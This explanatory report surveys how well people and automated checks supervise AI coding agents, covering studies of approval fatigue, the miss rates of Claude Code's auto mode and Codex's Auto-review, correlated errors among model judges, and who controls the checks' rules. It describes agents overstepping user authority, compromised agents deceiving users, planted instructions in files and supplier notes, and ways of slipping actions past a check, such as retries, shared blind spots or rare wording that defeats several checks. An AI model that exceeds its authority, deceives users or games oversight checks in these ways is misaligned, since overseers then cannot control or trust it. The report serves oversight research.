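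In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that required people to oversee algorithms used in government decisions. He concluded that people generally could not do the job these policies gave them. He also thought the requirement was itself harmful because it gave agencies false confidence in faulty algorithms and helped them and their suppliers avoid responsibility. He wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that any human oversight would work, before submitting both to public review. He did not propose a second algorithm to watch the first. Green wrote before AI agents were in common use, so it was still unknown how well people would do at approving an agent's actions.

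### The 1,053-tester study

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, the automated check in Claude Code.

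| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the commands and the check blocked 89%. (Anthropic published the 800, the 6 and the totals for refused and blocked commands. The other numbers follow by subtraction.)

Using both the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers refused about 5% of the commands that the check allowed, compared with nearly 15% of those it blocked. If their errors had been unrelated to the check's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, instead of six. Presumably some commands looked harmless to both the testers and the check.

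Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue during the session also explains only a small part of the gap between people and software, because about 83% of the testers who saw the command early still missed it.

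Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had a reason to prefer commands and conditions that suited its product. By November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison accepted that constant confirmation does not lead to safe behaviour, but noted that 11% of the commands still got past the check. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads.

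The testers' situation probably matters more than the sponsor's interests. The commands did not threaten their own code, so they risked little by clicking "yes". They also lacked a user's knowledge of the project, which is the reason to ask the user at all. Developers working on their own projects would probably do better, but to match the automated check they would have to refuse about six and a half times as many dangerous commands as the testers did.

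A check that blocked everything would score 100% on this test, so how often the check blocks harmless actions also matters. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic ran the check on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Neither test measures how often someone might alter the check or switch it off.

### Real sessions and harder tests

Anthropic also compared real work done in the two modes, using the flagged sessions that it had a model grade in mid-2026. All came from users who had agreed to let the company analyse their data. The model rated harm from 0 to 10, with deleting rows from a database that a live service depends on counting as a 7. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was higher in the manually approved sessions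 at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

These users were not randomly assigned to a mode. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, so the manual sessions may have included more work in which serious harm was possible. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the pipeline had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions (invented numbers), serious harm would have turned up in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have had the higher rate. And if the grading model misses the same kinds of harm as the automated check, the grades will make auto mode look safer than it is.

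Anthropic strengthened the check after outside testers tried to get harmful actions past it. The check's miss rate on their tests then fell from 12% to 7%, though the company warns that this figure does not apply to ordinary use.

In an earlier test that came closer to ordinary use, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The check missed 17% of them, or about nine cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. A user who writes "clean up the PR", for example, has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic conceded that the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

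*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested an earlier version of auto mode on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the limits of the agent's authority were not. The automated check missed 81% of the actions that exceeded that authority. It did not examine some kinds of action at all, but it also missed 70% of the overreaching actions it did examine, and it wrongly blocked 32% of the acceptable ones.

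The check's miss rate ranges from 7% to 81% depending on the test. It misses few plainly dangerous commands but many whose danger depends on what the user meant. Users have an advantage in judging the latter because they know what they meant, but the 1,053 testers could not use it because they had no project of their own. A fair test of that advantage would give developers ambiguous requests about their own code.

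### What independent experiments found

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

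Thirty-four participants decided on every action. They spent about eight seconds on each and blocked roughly 60% of the overreach. For another 44 participants, a model reviewed the actions first, let eight through and referred ten to the participant. Those ten included all seven cases of overreach, but the participants approved 46% of the overreach. They had fewer prompts than the first group but were no stricter. If the software had blocked all ten actions, it would have stopped all the overreach, along with three of the 11 actions that the task required.

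A third group wrote rules in advance and blocked only about 40%, mostly because they told the assistant to ask first and then said yes when it did.

Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Among the participants who decided on everything, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Yan counted both as overreach because nobody had asked for them, though many people would welcome the call.

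In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied requests that look harmless unless the approver knows what came before. In one example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the user sees no reason in the approval request to refuse.

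Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them in violation of the user's instructions. The researchers divided them into four groups of 20, which saw different amounts of information:

| What the prompt showed | Violations approved | Acceptable requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
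| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequences spelled out | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The better prompts more than halved dangerous approvals, and most of that improvement came from adding facts. The last step only reorganised the facts and may have had no effect, since the uncertainty range for that comparison includes zero. People also took about twice as long to answer the better prompts, so a developer who faces a hundred a day would spend nearly half an hour more on them.

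Hossain and colleagues separately tested the software meant to supply those descriptions of consequences. It detected 89% of the violations. When they let it block actions by itself, the share of attacks that did harm fell from 43% to 5% for one agent. People with the best prompt still approved 24% of the violations they saw, and people would do worse in practice because the software cannot describe a violation it has missed.

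People did especially badly when the agent itself was deceiving them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed. Technical experts were often easier to deceive, because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its output.

The independent studies also found that people approve many things they should refuse, but their figures are mostly less extreme than Anthropic's. One reason may be that dangerous requests were rarer in Anthropic's test. Its testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session and missed it 86% of the time. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, where half the requests were violations, people with a plain prompt missed 55%. In Yan's study, where seven of 18 actions were overreach, people missed 40%. Someone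 who has just seen two suspicious requests is likely to look harder at the third. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation, but the frequency of dangerous requests in real coding sessions is probably closer to that in Anthropic's test.

### How much of the problem is fatigue

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. It also cites Google DeepMind researchers who anticipate that attackers will deliberately wear reviewers out.

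In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests on GitHub. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30% to 37%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains these changes, but they did not measure the code's quality. If the agents improved, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more and comment less.

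Fatigue also affects how many actions a check should refer to a person. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that referring more actions can make a system less safe, because routine requests use up the attention needed for dangerous ones. The testers' refusal rates give a rough idea of the effect. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests in a session, ten of them dangerous and evenly spread, and the user refuses 17% of the dangerous ones among the first 50 requests and 5% after that. A user who reviews all 200 will stop 0.8 dangerous requests on average. If software refers only 40 requests, including nine of the dangerous ones, the same user will stop about 1.5. That is nearly twice as many, but the software could stop all nine by blocking them itself.

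But people who are trying hard also miss things. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic tests did not reveal. The programmers failed to fix the error in 43 of 71 cases, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence in the result four or five out of five.

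In 65 of the 71 cases the programmers did more checking than the compulsory tests, but often in ways that could not have exposed the error. For example, one program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five cases the programmers produced evidence of the error but failed to recognise it.

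Feedback seemed to help. After the programmers saw how their first three solutions had performed, the share of hidden errors they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the next three. A visible failure also made them more alert, though perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came immediately after one, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The one-in-11 result comes from just six people.

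*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved some type of action without a close look, so attention to one kind of work does not guarantee attention to another. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without a close look more often than those who didn't. They may have used agents more, but knowing about the danger evidently does not prevent careless approval.

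### Actions, plans and consequences

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject only 3% of the individual actions they are asked to approve, but 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. Users are evidently willing to refuse when the question seems worth their attention.

However, a rejection rate does not measure accuracy. If 99% of commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve nearly all of them. Users may also reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because they noticed a danger. The difference in rejection rates suggests that people engage more with plans, but it does not show that they are better at catching harmful ones.

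In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent that operates websites, with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions when supervision centred on plans, but participants supervising this way were not correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they appeared on the screen. Reviewing a plan may therefore prevent some mistakes without making people better at catching the rest.

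Individual prompts often give people little information to judge by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt had not included enough information. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

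In the three user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors when they read an agent's steps in the usual long list. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but hardly more accurate.

Software does not do better than people at every kind of review. Among 3,109 pull requests in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), projects accepted 45% of those that only AI tools had reviewed and 68% of those that only people had reviewed. The AI tools' comments often gave developers little to act on. Acceptance is a poor measure of safety, since a strict reviewer should reject some changes. Still, people may keep an advantage in deciding whether a change is worth having, which is a broader job than recognising a destructive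 command.

Human oversight can relocate risk too. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites designed to manipulate visitors. The supervisors avoided some of the tricks, sometimes without noticing them. But they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the page, and they left some judgements to the agent they would otherwise have made themselves. This made them more vulnerable to manipulation in parts of the site the agent was not dealing with.

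## Experiments on whether automated checkers share errors

The automated check in Anthropic's study missed 11% of the dangerous commands. An obvious response is to add a second check, built on another company's model, and to run a command only if both allow it. How much this helps depends on whether the two checks miss the same commands. Let *m* be the miss rate of each check and *ρ* the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both checks always miss the same commands. The share of dangerous commands that gets past both is

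*m*² + *ρ* · *m*(1 − *m*).

With *m* = 0.11, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Share that both checks miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 3.2% |
| 0.4 | 5.1% |
| 0.6 | 7.1% |
| 1 | 11% |

The second check catches about nine tenths of what the first one misses if their errors are uncorrelated, but about a third if the correlation is 0.6. The correlation also matters when many companies replace their approvers with checks built on a few models, because closely correlated errors would produce a common-cause failure across companies instead of scattered mistakes.

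### Measuring shared mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore subtract the agreement that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach by chance. Their measure, CAPA, is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

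Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were unrelated, both would be right 64% of the time and they would pick the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, for an expected agreement of about 65%. If they actually agree on 75% of the questions, CAPA is about 0.28. A score of zero means they agree no more than unrelated models would. The full version also uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so a shared mistake counts for more when both models give the wrong answer a high probability.

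Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so the researchers doubted that difficulty explained the trend.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models that answered 14,042 questions, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a different set of 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Again, the more accurate models shared more errors, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. One Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly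 stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

For a third dataset, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, then simulated 20 employers, each interviewing a quarter of applicants. If the employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer instead interviewed the quarter rated highest by a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so the gap overstates the effect of shared errors. Still, employers who believed they were deciding separately would often have rejected the same people.

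### Models that judge similar models

Errors shared by a check and the agent it reviews also matter. For example, if an agent wrongly classifies a folder as containing only temporary files, a check that makes the same mistake will have no reason to block the agent from deleting it.

Goel and colleagues had nine models mark, without an answer key, the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. This held after the researchers accounted for the marked models' accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 across judges. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

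According to Kim and colleagues, a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself. It therefore overrates models less accurate than it is, especially those from its own developer. It also underrates more accurate models, because it marks their correct answers as wrong when its own answer would be wrong. Kuai and colleagues (2026), cited in *Three Ceilings* (2026), also associate closer dependence between a judge and a model with excessive approval.

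These experiments used exam questions, and nobody made a model less similar while keeping it equally capable. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they have therefore not shown that similarity causes the favouritism.

### Newer models and hard questions

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three models from different companies, all much newer than those in the two 2025 studies: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model chose the better of two answers in 400 cases. They were right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. When one model was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. A majority vote was right in 93.3% of cases, barely better than the models' average. On 300 safety-related comparisons, the vote was right 68% of the time, compared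 with 71% for the average model.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, dispute how to interpret such results. Two students who both fail the hardest questions in an exam do not necessarily share misconceptions. Jo and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each question in the two sets of exam questions that Kim's team had used (Nikhil Garg worked on both studies). After they accounted for difficulty, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

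But they estimated difficulty from the same models' answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard, and adjusting for difficulty will hide the shared errors it is supposed to isolate. To demonstrate this, they trained 40 closely related prediction programs. When they analysed those programs alone, the errors seemed unrelated. The correlation appeared only after they added programs of other kinds. For the collection that covered more models, they concluded that some excess similarity was real, because it followed model families and developers. They could not tell which explanation was right for the other collection.

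Hossain and colleagues also adjusted the correlation between the most capable models for difficulty. When they measured difficulty by how often older, smaller models failed, the correlation barely changed, staying at about 0.47. It fell to 0.28 when they instead used how often the other capable models failed. This second adjustment may also remove some shared blind spots, so 0.28 is probably too low an estimate of the correlation that difficulty cannot explain.

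A dangerous command that gets past both of a company's checks does the same damage whatever the reason, but the right remedy depends on why both checks missed it. If current models share a blind spot, a different kind of reviewer could help, but if the command is hard for anyone to recognise, a person may miss it too.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, separately object that CAPA counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones. They counted only shared wrong answers and adjusted for wrong answers that most models tend to choose. Across 38 models and ten sets of questions, pairs still failed together more often than chance would predict. The excess was about half as large for the pairs whose writing differed most in its underlying patterns, as measured with a file-compression program. However, their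 baseline uses each model's overall error rate, so it does not fully account for question difficulty.

Some apparent shared errors may not be errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three judges reviewed 84 cases that another model had confidently got wrong, and they repeated its mistake in 218 of 252 verdicts, against 121 expected. The judges may have applied the written criteria correctly, with the official answers departing from them. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between three companies' models on 568 questions, but sensible forecasters will also all be wrong together when something surprising happens.

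### How much a bigger panel helps

Researchers often express the cost of shared errors as an effective number of independent votes. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation *ρ*, it is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

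Adding copies of the same model helps even less. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters, and the group did no better than a single copy.

Using two different models can still catch more errors than running one model twice. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared reviews of material with 150 known errors. Two reviews by the same model found 43% of the errors, while one review by each of two different models found 57%.

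The second model doesn't have to be as capable as the first. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, six of the most capable models were wrong 11% of the time on average, and smaller models that anyone can download were wrong 34% of the time. But the correlation between the two groups' errors was only 0.07, compared with 0.42 between capable models from different companies. Those averages imply that a capable model and a small one would both be wrong in about 4.8% of cases, compared with about 5.3% for two capable models. The small model would therefore catch slightly more of the first model's errors, though it would probably also block many more harmless actions.

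### Combining people and models

People's errors are not independent either, since approvers may share training, deadlines and fatigue. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models are worth. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16 between people's errors. But the comparison favours people, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 annotators had chosen. If most annotators made the same mistake, it would count as correct, and a model that avoided it would count as wrong. The estimate also treats annotators as interchangeable, so it doesn't measure how similar the errors of colleagues in one office would be.

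There is better evidence that people and models make different mistakes. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four models tried to recognise synthetic images presented as legal evidence. The correlation between any two models' results was 0.66 to 0.84, but between people and any one model it was only 0.26 to 0.34. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared two specially trained models, working together, with the majority view of 48 experts on 89 research pitches. Only the models were right on 32 pitches, only the experts were right on 13, and both were wrong on 20.

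Turning those differences into better decisions is harder. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared committees of people with a model on AI safety judgements. The committees were right 62.5% of the time and the model 65.3%. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would have been right about 78% of the time. Showing people the model's help raised or lowered their accuracy by only a few percentage points, and software that chose between the human and model answers gained little. People were relatively strong at judging deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims, while the model was stronger on bias and fairness.

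*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) followed a customer-service system for four and a half months and found that neither the human reviewers nor the model judge was consistently better. It recommends keeping both, along with the audits that compare them.

An approval system has an advantage here because it can block an action whenever either reviewer objects, without determining which one is right, though it will also stop more harmless actions. Suppose the first check misses 11% of dangerous actions. Adding a second model that also misses 11%, with a correlation of 0.56, would lower the combined miss rate to 6.7%. Adding a person who misses 40%, as participants did in Yan's study, would lower it to 4.4% if their errors were unrelated to the check's. Under the same assumption, a person who misses 86%, like Anthropic's testers, would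 lower it only to 9.5%, and with the testers' actual overlap with the check, it was 10.4%. Adding a human reviewer is therefore valuable if they pay attention, but nearly useless if they approve almost everything.

### Rare and severe failures

These experiments measure common mistakes on ordinary questions. If a failure never appears in a test of 1,000 cases, the test shows only, with 95% confidence, that the failure affects less than about 0.3% of cases, which could still mean about 3,000 failures in a million actions.

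Average correlation is also a poor way to detect rare shared failures. Two checks might each miss 11% of dangerous actions, with unrelated errors except that one dangerous action in 10,000 contains wording that defeats both. This exception would raise the correlation between their errors by less than 0.001, too little for an experiment of this size to detect. An attacker who discovered the wording could still use it every time.

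Correlation can even fall as joint decisions get worse. Hossain and colleagues took the votes of ten small models and changed the official answers in a fifth of the cases. They chose cases in which models biased towards the first or second answer listed had already voted for the answer that the change made wrong. The average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel appeared more independent, but only 79% of the decisions with the most agreement were now correct. An attacker could produce the same pattern by looking for cases in which several models share a weakness.

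Safeguards that don't rely on one model checking another may also fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether different methods of making AI safe would fail under the same conditions, but describes its analysis as exploratory and calls for experiments. To learn about severe failures, researchers would have to search for inputs that defeat several safeguards at once, because a random sample of questions is unlikely to contain any.

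## Where control sits in AI oversight already automated

Anthropic's documentation of Claude Code's auto mode shows who can change the check's rules, control the information it receives or switch it off.

### Permissions that users had already given away

Many developers had stopped approving individual commands before auto mode became the default in August 2026. Two months earlier, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing permission, a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Five percent allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts a general-purpose programming language such as Python, which is almost as permissive. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these two figures are shares of all active users or only of those with a standing permission,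 in which case they would together cover about a quarter of active users.

A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that turns off nearly all approvals and safety checks. Sixty-two percent of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a command. In an extreme case inside OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found a settings file that always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself without the usual restrictions.

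For these users, control had moved from the prompt to a settings file they might have written in a hurry months before. They couldn't refuse commands they never saw, so the fair comparison for auto mode is often with no review at all. Claude Code ignores the broadest standing permissions while auto mode is on, so the check covers commands that would otherwise have run unseen. Those permissions take effect again when the user switches to another mode. Developers who carefully read every prompt gain nothing from this, because they were already reviewing those commands.

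### What the check reviews and what it sees

Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes how Claude Code handles each action in auto mode:

1. It applies fixed rules from the user and the administrator, which can allow the action, refuse it or force a prompt.
2. It lets the agent read files, and edit those in the project folder, with a few exceptions.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the check.

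Whoever writes the rules for the first step therefore decides which actions skip the model's check. Claude Code keeps narrow permissions, such as one for running a project's tests, and Anthropic warns that a narrow rule can still let through a destructive version of the command. Users can close most of this gap with a setting that sends almost every command to the model, but they have to turn it on and accept some delay.

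The choice of model is another control point. Auto mode's first judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which worked in two stages. The first stage gave a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it flagged an action, the second stage reasoned before deciding. Anthropic reports that the first stage alone missed 6.6% of real cases of agents going too far and blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second stage cut those false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. How strict to make the check is a judgement, and Anthropic made it for everyone who uses the default.

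By late November 2026, the default judge was Claude Sonnet 5, and developers could choose another model through a setting on their own computers. If Sonnet 5 is unavailable, Claude Code often uses the model running the session instead. That model then judges its own actions, which is worrying if models tend to overlook mistakes like their own.

Anthropic also decides what the judge can read. The judge sees the user's messages, the project's instructions and most of the agent's actions. It does not see the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue for a bad command, or the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might plant instructions. When Anthropic tried including this material, the judge was worse at catching agents that went too far. It missed the fewest when it saw only the actions, without the user's messages, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked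 for.

Because some information is hidden from auto mode's check, it can't determine whether an agent trying to cancel "job abc123" looked up that ID or made it up. In a few situations, Claude Code supplies the missing fact. For example, before a command that would discard unsaved work, it looks for such work and passes the result to the check. KelpDAO's verifier approved a false transfer because attackers controlled the data it read. Auto mode's check reads less, so it is harder to manipulate in that way but also less able to detect that an agent has misunderstood the situation.

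Projects often contain a document called CLAUDE.md, with instructions such as never to overwrite shared code history, and both the agent and the model that checks it follow those instructions. Anyone who can edit the document may be able to influence both models at once, which is a possible common-cause failure. Anthropic has closed a more direct route by making the check ignore formal rules in a project's own settings files, because a downloaded project could otherwise bring its own permissions.

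### Who can change the rules

The check's rules are ordinary sentences, which Claude Code sorts into four lists. One describes what the company trusts, such as its own servers. Another contains "hard" blocks, which apply whatever the user wants. A third contains "soft" blocks, and the last contains exceptions to them. A user can also override a soft block with a request that names the exact action.

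Developers can add to these lists but cannot delete an administrator's entries. However, exceptions outrank soft blocks, so a developer's exception can cancel a company's soft block. An administrator who wants a firm limit has to use a hard block or a fixed rule that stops the action before it reaches the check.

Companies use these powers. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, reports that engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, block the most dangerous deletion commands outright. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, a manager stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people, and teams that handle core intellectual property changed the check's instructions to make it stricter or more lenient. Garner also made auto mode the default for all 550 employees through a single central setting, so a mistake in that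 setting would affect all of them.

Claude Code can also draft the list of trusted infrastructure. If the check has blocked several actions and the user has not described their environment, the program offers to write the entries after examining the project and recent commands. The user then accepts or discards the whole draft. This should reduce false alarms, many of which come from missing context. But someone tired of being blocked may accept the draft without reading it, which moves approval fatigue from single commands to rules that affect every later session.

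A developer who writes their own list must decide whether to include Anthropic's built-in rules. If they do, Anthropic's future changes take effect automatically. If they don't, they lose every built-in rule in that list, possibly including the hard block on sending private data elsewhere, and any later improvements. Users of smart contracts face a similar choice between code that someone can upgrade and code that nobody can repair.

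Anthropic has powers that no customer shares. It can switch auto mode off from its own servers, after which new sessions start with manual prompts. It is also gradually moving the judging of actions onto those servers. If the server returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code refuses to run it, so a breakdown should delay commands rather than let them run unreviewed. Central control lets Anthropic repair a weakness quickly for everyone, but it also means that developers who have read every rule on their own computers still rely on a model they cannot inspect, running on somebody else's machine.

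### Handing control back to a person

Manual prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and nobody outside Anthropic can change these limits. Auto mode resumes as soon as the user approves the next action, so the person may be in charge for only a few seconds.

The limit matters because each new attempt gives a dangerous action another chance to get past the check. If every attempt had an independent 11% chance of getting through, the miss rate in Anthropic's tester study, an agent would have about a 30% chance of succeeding within three attempts and a 69% chance within ten. Real attempts are not independent, since the same command will usually get the same result, and Claude Code instructs a blocked agent not to look for a workaround. These percentages are probably too high for an agent that repeats the same command, though perhaps not for one that keeps changing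 its approach.

Some sessions run unattended, with nobody to prompt. Anthropic originally designed Claude Code to end these sessions when they reached the limit. According to the current documentation, it now refuses the action but lets the agent keep working. This is more convenient for long overnight tasks, but it removes a point at which a runaway agent would have had to stop.

Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default, so a developer who returns after three refusals has even more to catch up on. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, deals with this by going back to checking each action himself whenever a session touches live infrastructure. He takes control before anything goes wrong, while he still knows what the agent is doing. This works only if the user recognises in advance which sessions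 are dangerous.

### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI placed its control points somewhat differently. Its reviewer considers only requests to go beyond Codex's sandbox. In an illustration that Trębacz and colleagues base on use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases and asked the user in three. Under manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts.

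The sandbox settings therefore decided about 93% of the cases before they reached the reviewer. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users to adjust the sandbox if too many routine requests need review, and warns that broad standing permissions can remove the boundary that the reviewer guards.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the model reviews | Most commands and network requests, and edits outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
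| Results of earlier commands | Hidden | Shown |
| The agent's explanations | Hidden | Shown, apart from its private reasoning |
| If company and user rules conflict | A user's exception can override a soft block | Company policy wins |
| Repeated refusals | Prompts return after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The current turn stops after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

Codex's reviewer can see where a job number came from, but it is also exposed to instructions an attacker has planted in a file. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer considers the approval but may still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that type of block. OpenAI publishes its default policy with Codex's code.

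The reviewer refused 99.3% of synthetic attacks that used planted instructions to steal data or run harmful code, and 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far. It approves about 99% of the real requests it receives. If nearly all of those requests are harmless, the high approval rate does not suggest that the review is too lenient.

In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, an outside company commissioned by Anthropic, tested both products on 72 scenarios with planted instructions, running each scenario ten times. No attacks succeeded against the three Claude models with reported results for auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of that difference came from the agents themselves, because with approvals and checks off, 0.09% of attacks succeeded against recent Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The results therefore don't show that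 hiding information from the check works better. Auto-review stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, while auto mode had almost none to stop. OpenAI has since released a new version.

As with auto mode, the vendor chooses the reviewer. *Purpose-Built Agent Models* (2026) reports that on April 16, 2026, OpenAI changed the reviewer named in Codex's code from GPT-5.4 to "codex-auto-review". It managed the switch with feature flags, which let a developer turn parts of a program on or off remotely. Two weeks later, Trębacz and colleagues still described the reviewer as a version of GPT-5.4. Both accounts could be right if the new name initially referred to that model. The name would then work like the address of an upgradeable contract, staying the same even if OpenAI later changed the model behind it.

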